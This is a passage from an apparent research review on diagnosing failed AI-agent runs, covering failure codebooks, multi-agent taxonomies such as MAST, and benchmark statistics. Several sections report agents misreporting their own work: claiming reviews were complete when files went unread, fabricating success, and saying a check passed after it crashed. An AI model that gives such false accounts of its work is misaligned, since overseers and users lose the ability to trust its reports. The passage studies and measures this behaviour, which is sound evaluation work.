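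A loop is easy to spot, but it is often a symptom of another failure. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* gives the example of an agent that misunderstands an instruction at its first step, which nobody notices until it falls into an endless loop. Whether the loop is the cause depends on what the agent needed to get out of it. If the answer was already in the log, for instance in the error message, the label is looping. In another case, an agent might repeatedly search a hospital database for "heart attack" and get nothing, because the records use the diagnostic code I21. Its query is valid, and the empty result doesn't show what is wrong. If nothing else in the log reveals how the records are coded, the cause is missing domain knowledge. If the scaffold deleted the earlier attempts, so the agent could not see that it was repeating itself, the cause is context loss. The message list for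 the repeated calls will show whether this happened.

It is usually easy to tell whether an agent chose to stop early or was cut off, since the log normally records which limit ended the run. But if an agent loops until its tokens run out, the loop explains the failure better than the limit does. A reply that breaks off mid-sentence probably hit the cap on a single response. Some scaffolds treat any message without a tool request as the end of the run, so an agent that paused to ask a question may not have meant to finish. An agent that submits a partial answer with almost no budget left has made a sensible choice, so "premature" does not apply. If the agent was making steady progress when it hit the limit, none of the seven causes fits, and the run should go under "other" as "out of budget". Many such runs suggest that the test's budget was too small.

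To identify context loss, the reader needs the exact messages the model received when it made the error. If the information is missing from them, the scaffold trimmed it or a summary dropped it. If it is there, the model failed to use it. All three cases count as context loss, but they need different repairs, so the reader should record which one occurred. If the scaffold cut off a tool result before the model saw the relevant part, this is not context loss, because the agent never had the information. In the second version of the archive run, the rule stayed in view and the agent averaged all 400 records anyway, which counts as context loss by the model. If the agent had mentioned the rule and then decided to break it, the label would be "other", because the agent had not lost the rule.

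People argue most about the line between an honest mistake and a false report, because it sounds like a question about motives. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) avoids motives by defining overclaiming as asserting something in the final response that the evidence in the agent's own context contradicts. The agent in the archive run followed its remaining instructions when it submitted 51.0, so the wrong answer is an honest mistake. Its statement at step 19 that it had checked the answer is a false report, because the log shows that the check crashed at step 18.

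Sometimes the log neither supports nor contradicts an agent's claim. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that rebuilt a software plugin, tested it on its own with a stand-in for the real program, and told the user that it "should start normally". When the user tried it, it hung. They count such claims as unfaithful because a narrow test does not establish the wider result. That is reasonable for someone relying on the agent's report, but the label then depends on how much evidence a reader thinks a claim needs. In a codebook for several readers, a narrower rule is easier to apply. A claim about an action ("I ran the tests") is false if the log contains no such action. A claim about a result ("the plugin works") is false only if the log already contradicted it when the agent made it, so the plugin claim counts as an honest mistake.

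A wrong command can come from ignorance of the tool or ignorance of the subject. A workable test is whether the tool's manual or a textbook on the subject would have prevented the error. The manual would have prevented the miscounted withdrawals, and the textbook the decibel error. The test is harder to apply to specialised software, because choosing the right options takes knowledge of the subject. Suppose a statistics tool assumes by default that two groups vary equally, and the agent accepts the default for groups that clearly don't. The manual mentions the setting, but knowing when to change it takes statistics, so the label is "missing domain knowledge".

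### How often agents claim work they did not do

Smyth and colleagues built five tasks in which an agent had to review a set of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs. The files all fit in each model's context window, so an agent had no technical reason to skip any. The researchers tested 12 models, most of them 20 times per task, for 1,140 runs in total. A program checked each log and counted a file as read if at least one line unique to it had reached the model. A language model then compared the agent's report with the list of files counted as read.

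In 67.9% of the runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 52.8% of those runs, it explicitly claimed that its review was complete, in 27.5% it didn't mention the gap, and in 19.6% it admitted it. The researchers had planted defects in the files. The agent missed 58.2% of them in runs where it falsely claimed a full review, compared with 32.4% in runs where it opened every file.

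The definition of a false claim affects which model looks more honest. Among incomplete reviews, Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed completeness in 9.8% and Claude Opus 5 in 59.0%. But Grok-4.6 failed to mention the gap in another 65.9%, which Claude Opus 5 never did. If those omissions count, Grok-4.6 misled the user in about 76% of its incomplete reviews and Claude Opus 5 in 59%. A codebook therefore has to state whether failing to mention a gap counts as a false claim. Under the test in the table above it does not, which suits the search for causes but would be too lenient for judging honesty.

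The researchers made the tasks behind these rates large and demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably bring out the behaviour. They also designed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have put Anthropic's models at a disadvantage. The rates should not be used to predict how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary work.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, sorted 1,730 failed runs from τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-Bench, by the wording of the agent's last message. Phrases such as "has been processed" or "all set" marked a false success, and phrases such as "I cannot" or "transferred to a human" marked an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous. False successes made up 36% of the runs, honest failures 44% and ambiguous cases 21%. The share of false successes was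 between 45% and 48% for airline and retail tasks but only 3% for telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check what had happened. That fits the idea that checking discourages false reports, though Advani cautions that one such domain can't establish it.

A hand check of 200 messages agreed with the wording rules 91.5% of the time, so the labels capture what the agents said fairly well, but they do not show whether it was false. An agent that cancelled the wrong booking and said "your booking has been cancelled" would count as a false success, although under this codebook it made an honest mistake. An agent that did everything right on a task with a faulty answer key would also count as a false success. Advani's second set of runs comes from AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in apps such as email and payments, where agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish.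 Among 1,879 failed runs with such a record, 75.8% were recorded as "success". These records remove any doubt about wording, but they still do not separate agents that misreported their work from agents that had not noticed a mistake.

Yang and colleagues studied real use instead of tests. They randomly sampled 435 work reports from conversations between developers and coding agents, compared each with the record of the work, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37%. Their definition of unfaithful is broader than the one used here because it includes claims that go beyond the evidence as well as claims that the evidence contradicts. The most common category was overstated success, often in reports of work that was partly done. In one case an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong place, and reported "Done".

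### What to label in each run

Two readers with the same definitions will still disagree if one labels the first error in a run and the other labels the error that sank it. Even with perfect agreement on every definition, the archive run gets a different label under each rule:

| Rule | Label for the archive run | What a developer would probably repair |
|---|---|---|
| One label, first error | Malformed command (step 3) | The description of the unpacking tool |
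| One label, blocking failure | Context loss (step 11) | The way the scaffold shortens the history |
| Every error | Malformed command, looping, context loss, tool misuse, false claim of completion | Unclear |

A blocking failure is the error that a run never recovers from. Here it is the step that produced the 51.0, whereas the first-error rule would select a problem that the agent had solved by step 7. The misspelled file name at step 18 counts as tool misuse because the script's syntax was valid and only someone who had seen the folder could have spotted the error.

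The first-error rule is a poor guide to causes in long runs, because agents make so many errors. In 44 failed runs of the team that worked with web pages and files, Barke and colleagues counted 295 errors, almost seven per run. The rule is quick, though, and it spares readers from judging whether the agent recovered, which they can get wrong. Barke and colleagues describe a run in which an earlier annotation, by Zhang and colleagues, had marked a failed web search as the decisive step. The agents had got round that problem by switching to a file-reading tool, and the run became unrecoverable only later, when one of them invented a file path.

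If each run gets a single label, the shares add up to 100% and a developer can compare them at a glance. But a single label leaves out everything else in the run, including the false report at step 19, which a safety evaluator might care about more than the wrong average. Allowing several labels per run keeps that information, but trivial errors can then dominate the totals. *Sanzaru* offers a compromise by assigning each run one failure mode plus separate yes-or-no flags for other behaviour of interest.

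Much of this conflict goes away if readers label individual errors instead of whole runs. Yang and colleagues allowed several labels per claim, but their 339 claims received only 350 category labels. Labeling every error takes time. Barke and colleagues marked every error first and then chose the critical one, which took 20 to 24 minutes per run, or 62.5 hours for all 170.

Marking every error also makes it possible to include successful runs, which have no blocking failure to label. In the SciCode runs, tool-use failures were as common in successes as in failures, which shows why successful runs are worth the extra reading. Kirgis and colleagues treat a failure label that is more common among successes as a sign that the definition is poor or that something else is causing the results.

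They also suggest computing how much the chance of success changes when the label is present. Suppose that 30 of 60 failed runs and 4 of 40 successful runs contain a loop. Runs with a loop then succeeded 4 times in 34, or 12%, and runs without one succeeded 36 times in 66, or 55%. We can't conclude from these figures alone that removing the loops would have rescued the runs, because hard tasks could cause both the loops and the failures.

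## Published taxonomies for coding agents and other single agents

Analysts rarely have to write a codebook from scratch, because several research groups have published theirs, along with the share of failures in each category. Most of these studies cover agents working alone on software, where tests grade the result automatically and failed runs are easy to collect. The shares differ widely between studies, partly because some researchers labelled every error in a run, some labelled how the run ended, and others looked for the one error that decided the outcome.

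### Every error in the log

In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) labelled every error they could find in 148 logs. In some, a manager agent and a search agent, both running on OpenAI's o3-mini, answered questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web research. In the rest, a single agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired software from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. The researchers gave the software agent extra constraints, such as limits on output length, to draw out more errors.

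Four annotators with software debugging experience read each log step by step. For each error, they recorded the step, the type, the evidence, and whether the impact was low, medium or high. Other researchers then checked the labels in four rounds, bringing the total time to about two hours per log.

The taxonomy has 20 types of error in three families. Reasoning errors include inventing facts or tool results, misreading a tool's output, choosing the wrong tool, formatting output badly and ignoring an instruction. System execution errors include missing access keys, rejected logins, rate limits and timeouts. Planning and coordination errors include losing earlier information, repeating tool calls and drifting from the goal.

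The annotators found 841 errors, nearly six per log. Bad formatting and ignored instructions made up 353 of them (42%), but the annotators rated about 44% of these as low-impact. System execution errors were rare. Deshpande and colleagues argue that some rare types are important despite their low frequency, because an agent can often recover from misreading a result but not from the failure of a service it depends on.

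They also tested whether eight language models could identify the type and location of each of these errors from the raw logs. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both right 18% of the time on the GAIA logs and 5% of the time on the software logs. The software logs averaged more than 600,000 tokens, and three of the models could not process them at all. Most models scored zero on lost context, probably because the evidence for it is in two distant parts of the log. All the models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

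### How the run ended

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) gives each failed run a single label. The benchmark has 1,865 software problems, 731 of them public, and some would take a professional days. The researchers read a random sample of runs and listed the common failures. GPT-5 then read the last 20 turns of each failed run, wrote a paragraph of reasoning and picked the label. The researchers chose 20 turns because the labels matched human judgement better than with 10 or 40. As evidence that the method is reliable, they cite an 87% match between automatic and human labels from *SWE-agent* (2024), a study of an older agent.

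The published percentages are hard to interpret because some are shares of the runs in which the agent submitted a solution, and others are shares of the runs in which it did not. Dividing the published counts by all of a model's failed runs gives clearer percentages.

| Label | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted a wrong solution | 37% | 11% | 11% | 19% |
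| Submitted code with a syntax error | 23% | 8% | 3% | 30% |
| No submission: tool use | 18% | 70% | 5% | 39% |
| No submission: context overflow | 7% | 2% | 32% | 7% |
| No submission: stuck in a loop | 1% | 1% | 19% | 1% |
| Everything else | 14% | 9% | 29% | 4% |

(The counts have a problem of their own. They include 789 failed runs for GPT-4o, more than the number of public problems, so some problems must appear more than once or some runs must come from elsewhere.)

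GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the problems under these conditions, more than any other model, even though its column suggests that it was bad at using tools. The conditions probably explain part of this mismatch. Each run could last at most 50 turns and cost at most $2, and the published counts sort runs without a submission under only three labels, none of which means "out of budget". In the benchmark's main results, which did not have the $2 limit, GPT-5 solved 41.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 17.6% to 42.7%. If nothing else differed, removing the limit turned about a fifth of GPT-5's failures into successes, and about three in ten of Claude Sonnet 4's.

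Reading only the last 20 turns makes this worse, because the cause may lie much earlier in the log.

### The error that decided the outcome

*Failure as a Process* looked further back for causes, labelling whatever triggered the decisive error, the error that determined the failure. The study ran seven models in three scaffolds on Terminal-Bench and labelled 1,184 failed runs. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels with supporting evidence, then two people independently reviewed each full log and settled every label.

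| Group | Cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (57.9%) | False premise: acts on an unchecked assumption | 30.7% |
| | Specification neglect: ignores or forgets a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| | Output misreading | 4.4% |
| | Ignored signal: carries on despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| | Premature action: acts before basic checks | 3.7% |
| Competence (32.8%) | Knowledge gap: lacks knowledge of the subject or tool | 24.0% |
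| | Capability limitation: sound strategy, poor execution | 8.8% |
| Environment (9.4%) | Environment blocker | 8.8% |
| | Other | 0.6% |

In one run, the agent had to set up a shared folder and tried to use `sudo`, a program that runs commands with administrator rights. The system returned the error "sudo: not found", which meant only that the program was missing. The agent concluded that it lacked permission, built the folder in the wrong place, checked its work there and found no problems.

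"Epistemic" here means that the agent ignored, forgot or misread available information that it needed to avoid the error. The researchers infer that agents fail more often by misusing information than by lacking ability. The weak point in this definition is the word "available", because a reader who knows how the run ended can see which assumption needed checking. An agent that had no idea the assumption was doubtful arguably had a knowledge gap, so the boundary between the two largest causes in the table is unclear in such cases.

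*Aegis* (2025) studied GPT-4.1 on customer-service, file-handling and customer-records tasks. The agent had already gathered the information it needed but used it wrongly in 88% of failures on retail tasks, 75% on airline tasks, 60% on file tasks and 33% on customer-records tasks. For errors in handling tool output, the researchers also gave the model the failed operation on its own, without the rest of the conversation, and it consistently got it right. This is better evidence that the model could have done the operation than the judgment of someone reading the log.

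Two projects that generate training tasks for terminal agents also published failure counts, and both found trouble with checking. For *CLI-Universe* (2026), GPT-5.4 picked the one failure mode most responsible for each failed run on Terminal-Bench 2. The most common label was weak verification for Claude Opus (36% of its failures) and missing or incorrect verification for GPT (47%). *Toward Scalable Terminal Task Synthesis via Skill Graphs* (2026) also used a language model to sort failed runs:

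- In 42.2%, the agent passed tests it had written itself but had skipped part of the instructions.
- In 29.5%, it relied on a few hand-picked checks that missed the difficult cases.
- In 12.9%, it submitted without checking anything.
- In 7.0%, it kept calling software modules or options that do not exist.
- In 5.1%, it repeated a command with small edits until the budget ran out.
- In 3.3%, it saw tests fail, explained the failures away and submitted.

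### Set against the seven causes

Kunlun Zhu and colleagues (2025) sorted errors by the part of the agent that went wrong. The project's code page, ulab-uiuc's *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures*, lists five parts: memory, reflection (the agent's judgement of its own progress), planning, action, and the surrounding system. *AgentDebug*, the version presented at ICML in 2026, uses the same five. The team annotated 200 failed runs: 100 from simulated household chores, 50 from GAIA, and 50 from the simulated shop WebShop. A developer can use such a label to find the component that needs work, provided the log shows which component failed. If an agent averages the wrong records, it may have forgotten the rule for choosing them or planned badly, and the log often looks the same either way.

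The table lists the nearest match for each of the seven causes in five of these taxonomies. The matches are approximate, since most of the published definitions are only a line long.

| Cause | Deshpande and colleagues | Deng and colleagues | *Failure as a Process* | *CLI-Universe* | *AgentDebug* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed command | Formatting error | Tool use | Knowledge gap | None | Format error; parameter error |
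| Tool misuse | Tool selection; misread output | Tool use | Output misreading | Reasoning–action mismatch | Misalignment; outcome misinterpretation |
| Context loss | Context handling failure | Context overflow, in part | Specification neglect | Context loss | Retrieval failure; over-simplification |
| Looping | Resource abuse | Stuck in a loop | A behaviour after the failure | Step repetition | None |
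| Premature termination | None | None | None | Premature termination | Progress misjudgement, in part |
| False claim of completion | Invented tool results, in part | None | A behaviour after the failure | None | None |
| Missing domain knowledge | Invented facts, in part | None | Knowledge gap | None | None |
| Not among the seven | Service errors; goal deviation | Wrong solution; syntax error; wrong file | False premise; environment blocker | Weak or missing verification | Constraint ignorance; step limits |

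Deng and colleagues' taxonomy groups the most causes under single labels. Its "Wrong solution" label describes the submitted code, so it can cover failures caused by lost context, missing knowledge or a misread result. Deshpande and colleagues' taxonomy makes the finest distinctions, and several of its types, such as rate limits and rejected logins, would count as test faults in the screening described earlier. So would some categories in Barke and colleagues' taxonomy. According to Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents*, four of that taxonomy's nine categories cover requests that were underspecified or unsupported, actions that safety controls blocked, and system failures.

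*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) is the closest match to the seven causes. It groups ten failure modes under reasoning, control flow and action. They include premature termination, step loops, missed context, faulty tool calls and "termination miss", where the agent doesn't stop when it should. The taxonomy has no label for false reports.

*Failure as a Process* treats looping and false reports as what agents do once a run is already lost. In 15% of failed runs, the agent mostly repeated the same approach after the point where recovery no longer happened. The agent fabricated success in 26% of failed runs, and in 84% of those cases the fabrication began at or after that point. If this holds generally, an analyst who labels a run "looping" or "false claim of completion" has usually named a symptom and should look earlier in the log for the cause.

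The biggest omission from the seven causes is weak checking, which dominates both 2026 terminal-task projects. One argument for leaving it out is that a poor check doesn't produce the wrong code. Under the root-cause definition, it counts only if a better check would have rescued the run, which requires the agent to repair the error as well as notice it. *ReTerm* (2026) trained a terminal agent specifically to recover from mistakes. The agent recovered from no more than 32% of errors in planning, implementation, verification or time management, and did better only with faulty commands. Still, an agent can't repair an error it doesn't notice. A codebook could record the original error as the cause and add a separate yes-or-no flag for whether the agent ran a check that could have caught it.

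### Why the shares do not compare

The archive run would get a different label in almost every taxonomy. Deshpande and colleagues would record several errors, including a badly formatted command, repeated tool calls and lost context. Deng and colleagues would probably label it "wrong solution". It would be "specification neglect" in *Failure as a Process*, "context loss" in *CLI-Universe*, and something close to "partial implementation" (the 42.2% category) in *Toward Scalable Terminal Task Synthesis via Skill Graphs*. None of these labels is wrong, but a developer who relied on the last one would work on the model, even though the scaffold had deleted the rule.

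Taxonomies can also use the same name for different behaviour. In the codebook above, premature termination means stopping with the task unfinished and budget left, but in the skill-graph study it means submitting finished code without any check. The threshold for a loop is also ten repetitions in that study and three in the codebook, so an agent that repeats a command five times is looping only under the codebook's definition.

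The scaffold alone can change the share of failures in a category, even when the tasks, labels and annotators are identical. In *Failure as a Process*, epistemic errors caused 57% of Claude Sonnet 4's failures in the OpenHands scaffold and 80% in Terminus2. A 20-point difference between two papers on such a category may therefore be unrelated to the models.

The choice of runs also affects how often each cause of failure appears. *Failure as a Process* planned 5,040 runs, of which 1,197 crashed or never finished, and kept only the 89 of 240 tasks that every combination of model and scaffold had completed. This makes the comparison between systems fair but probably understates how often the environment is to blame. Incomplete task descriptions can distort these counts too. Deng and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved 25.9% of their problems with a written list of requirements and 8.4% without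 one. They attribute much of the drop to tests that reject valid solutions, for example because a function has an unexpected name. Labelling those extra failures "wrong solution" would blame the agent for gaps in the instructions.

### Code that works and still can't be used

Most of these failure counts come from runs that an automatic grader marked as failed, so they leave out problems that the grader doesn't check for. METR's *Research Update* examined these problems in August 2025. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, gave 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects to an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

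METR then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and found none that a maintainer could accept without substantial further work. The reviewers sorted the problems into five categories, and a submission could have problems in more than one.

| Problem | Failed the tests (11 runs) | Passed the tests (4 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
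| Documentation missing or substandard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and typing faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Apart from core functionality, the problems were about as common in code that passed the tests as in code that failed, so they do little to explain the failures. But they do explain why the passing code was less useful than its test results suggested. METR estimated that the four passing submissions needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time the original job took.

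Four runs is a tiny sample, and both projects enforce stricter standards than most software does. METR also used a basic scaffold and suggests that project-specific prompts with good examples might close some of the gap. An agent that read the project's rules on documentation and ignored them would have failed for a different reason than one that never looked for them. The five categories do not separate these cases, because they describe the submitted code and not the run.

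### How the failures have changed

Older studies show agents struggling with basic tasks such as editing files and searching code. In *SWE-agent*, the agent failed to recover from badly formed file edits in 23.4% of 248 failed runs, although about half of the runs failed because the solution was wrong or too narrow. *SWE-smith* (April 2025) reported that its agent's most common failure was not finding the right place in the code to change, and that the agent tended to get stuck paging through a file instead of searching it. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* summarises a 2025 study of 120 coding runs by Bouzenia and Pradel, which found repeated actions, incoherent reasoning and agents that ignored feedback from their tools. The 42% share of formatting and instruction errors in *TRAIL* dates from the same period.

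By 2026, mechanical errors had become much less prominent. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey with its own measurements, searched logs from four command-line benchmarks for failures with an obvious mechanical cause, such as invalid syntax, an unknown command or a wrong argument. The rate rounded to 0.0% on all four. A rate that low may mean the search patterns were too narrow, but it is consistent with *ReTerm*, where agents recovered from faulty commands more readily than from any other type of failure. Missing checks appeared to be more common, as the survey detected a check near the end of only 29.5% of runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

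*CLI-Universe* provides the best evidence that better models fail differently, because it applied the same labels to the same tasks for every model. Execution errors, such as repeating a step or disobeying the specification, made up 44% of failures for a relatively small 32-billion-parameter model, 23% for GPT and 16% for Claude Opus. The small model tended to get stuck, while the strongest models usually finished and submitted work they had not checked properly. The comparison covers models of different strength at one time, so it is only indirect evidence of a trend over time.

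A problem's share of failures can rise even when the problem isn't getting worse. Suppose an old agent fails 80 tasks in 100, 40 of them through broken commands and 20 through weak checking. A new agent fails 40, 4 through broken commands and 18 through weak checking. Weak checking's share of failures has risen from 25% to 45%, though the new agent makes that mistake slightly less often. Some of the shift may also come from the categories, since Deng and colleagues had no label for weak checking in 2025 and any such failures went into "wrong solution" or elsewhere.

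Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested newer models on work that automatic tests can't grade. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of the group's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the work by the standards they would apply to a colleague. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, had met the employee standard.

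These are scores against a marking scheme, not counts of failed runs, so they can't be compared with the 2025 percentages. They show that a model can lead on benchmarks and still fall short of what an employer expects, but not why. If every command worked and the agent finished and reported honestly, but the result still wasn't good enough, the run would fit none of the seven causes and would go under "other". An analyst who reads logs of this kind of work may need new categories.

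## Published taxonomies for teams of agents

Some systems divide a task among several agents, each with its own instructions and often its own conversation history. One agent may plan, others may search the web or write code, and another may check the result. A team can fail in nearly every way a single agent can. It can also lose information between agents, and an error that appears in one agent's messages may have started with another.

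### What changes when agents share a task

Suppose three agents do the archive task. A planner reads the instructions and tells an analyst to "average the column in the table", leaving out the rule about withdrawn records. The analyst averages all 400 records and gets 51.0. A checker, working from the same message, recomputes the average, also gets 51.0 and approves it. The analyst and the checker did what the planner asked, so nothing in their messages looks wrong. A reader can find the error only by comparing the instructions the planner read with the message it sent.

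The checker repeated the arithmetic but inherited the planner's omission. It would have caught the error only if it had seen the original instructions. Dividing work into roles can make this worse, because an analyst that notices the word "withdrawn" in the table may assume the planner has already dealt with it.

It can also be hard to decide which agent to blame. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a supervisor agent that tried to log in to an app with the help of a phone agent. The app expected a phone number as the username. The phone agent had this information but didn't share it, and the supervisor never asked, so the logins kept failing.

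### The Berkeley taxonomy

That paper introduced MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Later studies of agent teams usually start from it. The researchers, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, built it by grounded theory, as Barke and colleagues did. Annotators read 150 logs, averaging more than 15,000 lines, and grouped their notes into categories until they found no new kinds of failure in new logs. They then labelled logs independently and revised the definitions until they agreed closely. A language model applied the finished taxonomy to a larger set, which brought the total to 1,642 logs.

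The logs come from seven systems. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate software companies, with agents playing managers, programmers and testers. HyperAgent repairs software, AG2 solved mathematics problems, and a team built for AppWorld operates everyday apps. Magentic-One and OpenManus are general-purpose teams. Cemri and colleagues studied models from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families.

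| Group | Failure mode | What happens | Share | Possible in a lone agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System design issues (44.2%) | Disobey task specification | Breaks a stated requirement of the task | 11.8% | Yes |
| | Disobey role specification | Steps outside its assigned role, for example by making another agent's decisions | 1.5% | No |
| | Step repetition | Needlessly repeats steps already completed | 15.7% | Yes |
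| | Loss of conversation history | Loses recent messages and falls back to an earlier state | 2.8% | Yes |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | Does not recognise when the work should stop | 12.4% | Yes |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.3%) | Conversation reset | Restarts the dialogue without reason and loses progress | 2.2% | Rarely |
| | Fail to ask for clarification | Acts on unclear or incomplete information instead of asking | 6.8% | Yes, if it has a user to ask |
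| | Task derailment | Drifts away from the goal | 7.4% | Yes |
| | Information withholding | Does not share something another agent needs | 0.85% | No |
| | Ignored other agent's input | Disregards another agent's information or advice | 1.9% | No |
| | Reasoning–action mismatch | Reasons towards one action and takes another | 13.2% | Yes |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Premature termination | Ends the work before meeting its goals | 6.2% | Yes |
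| | No or incomplete verification | Skips some or all of the checking | 8.2% | Yes |
| | Incorrect verification | Checks the work but does so badly | 9.1% | Yes |

The shares add up to 100%, so they are shares of labels, not of runs. If 100 runs received 300 labels and 47 of those were for step repetition, that mode's share would be 15.7%, even though up to 47% of the runs could have repeated a step.

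Other papers sometimes reprint these figures in ways that make them look like new evidence. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which presents a new agent for investigations, applied MAST to its own logs and reports rates of 44.2% for system design and 23.5% for verification. Both match the Berkeley shares to the decimal, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence with different agents and tasks. The paper then adds the two shares to argue that its design removes over two-thirds of observed failures. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30% for the three groups, the shares from an earlier version of the Berkeley paper.

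### How much of MAST is about teamwork

Only three of the 14 modes strictly require a second agent: stepping into another agent's role, withholding information from another agent and ignoring another agent's input. Together they make up 4.25% of the labels. Even the most common "inter-agent" mode, reasoning–action mismatch, can occur just as easily in a single agent.

Teamwork problems may have caused more than 4% of the failures. MAST's labels describe what an agent did, but the reason may lie in a message it received or should have received. For example, if an agent repeats a step because another agent never reported finishing it, MAST would record step repetition.

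But most of the taxonomy carries over to single agents. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench and MAST*, applied it to 310 runs of an agent that diagnosed faults in computer services. The agent used the same scaffold, built with OpenAI's Codex, on three models: Gemini-3-Flash, Kimi-K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. Several of these researchers also helped create MAST.

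Step repetition, the most common mode in the Berkeley data, turned up in more than 90% of Kimi-K2's *successful* runs. That makes sense for this work, because someone diagnosing an outage has good reason to check the same measurement several times. Incorrect verification separated failures from successes much better. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* gives figures for the same three models:

| Model | Incorrect verification in failed runs | In successful runs |
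|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi-K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Sebin and colleagues are inconsistent about incorrect verification, calling it the strongest predictor of failure but later listing it among the flaws that agents can recover from. The figures are consistent with both readings, since half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs also contained an incorrect verification.

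Failures that require more than one agent become more visible when a developer adds a second model. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) studied agents that can consult a stronger model. In SWE-bench software repairs where something outside the agent chose when it consulted, a substantial share of the failures involved one agent ignoring the other's input. Weak checking was common with or without consultation. The paper labels only failed runs and warns that the labels do not show that a particular consultation caused a failure.

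MAST also covers few of the failures in the software around the agents. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorted failures reported in the research literature and on GitHub into 65 types. About 63% of the GitHub cases and 67% of the literature cases fell into types with no counterpart in MAST. When the researchers checked 50 cases one by one, 78% had no counterpart, compared with 66% under the type-by-type mapping. The two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50 cases, so the exact share is uncertain, but by either method MAST had no label for most of them. However, MAST divides coordination failures between agents more finely than the 65 types do.

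### Design or model?

Cemri and colleagues argue that many failures come from a team's design, and that better models alone will not remove them. They raised ChatDev's success rate by changing its design while keeping the same model. They also point to human organisations, which can fail disastrously with capable staff if the structure is bad. The failures they found differed between systems. The AppWorld team, which has a supervisor and no fixed workflow, often stopped too early, while OpenManus tended to repeat steps.

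The comparison between systems is the weakest of these arguments. The six teams with measured success rates failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks, but each had its own benchmark and some used different models, so differences in failure rate could come from the team's design, the benchmark or the model. The ChatDev experiment is better evidence because it kept the model the same, but it shows only that design contributed to failures in one system.

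The claim also depends on which failures the taxonomy includes. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that they concentrated on failures that better design could help with, so MAST has no label for an agent that lacks a fact or makes a mistake in its reasoning. If an agent uses the wrong formula, an annotator could record that nobody caught the mistake but not the mistake itself. The 44.2% for system design is a share of only the failures that MAST has labels for, so we can't infer from it what share of all failures come from design.

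*MAADBench* (2026) extends MAST with one group of labels for the abilities of individual agents and another for errors that follow from earlier errors. Reasoning errors, which MAST left out, and propagated errors were the most common failures for all five models tested. *MAADBench* classifies each failed action, so one early mistake may produce many propagated errors and inflate that category. This counting rule doesn't explain the frequency of reasoning errors as easily.

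The name "system design issues" also implies a cause, though the category only describes behaviour. In tests by Sebin and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B lost its conversation history in 24% of runs, Kimi-K2 in 7% and Gemini-3-Flash in none. MAST counts this as a design issue, but all three models ran in the same scaffold. The scaffold may still have been partly responsible, for example if it handled long histories badly and the weaker models produced longer ones.

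If a stronger model and a better hand-off between agents would each have prevented a failure on its own, both the model and the design are root causes. A developer who can't change the model has good reason to look at the design first. Someone judging what the model can do should not take the label "design issue" as proof that the model was capable.

The Berkeley study also used old models, none released after early 2025. Newer models may fail in fewer ways per run. Sebin and colleagues found 2.6 failure modes per failed run for Gemini-3-Flash, against 4.7 for Kimi-K2 and 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B. Gemini-3-Flash was also by far the most successful of the three, and it typically failed by accepting a conclusion without checking it properly. This suggests that MAST's verification group will stay relevant longer than, say, loss of conversation history, though all three models were working alone.

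### What it costs to split a task

A cleaner way to separate teamwork from ability is to give a model a problem it can solve alone and then divide the information between two copies of it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, did this with 32 kinds of puzzle and 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one condition a single copy saw the whole puzzle and had one chance to revise its answer. In the other, two copies saw different parts and could exchange up to 50 messages. A program scored each answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers averaged 50 attempts per condition. The "tax" is the difference:

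tax = average score alone − average score as a pair

If a model scores 0.90 alone and 0.60 as a pair, the tax is 0.30, or a third of its solo score.

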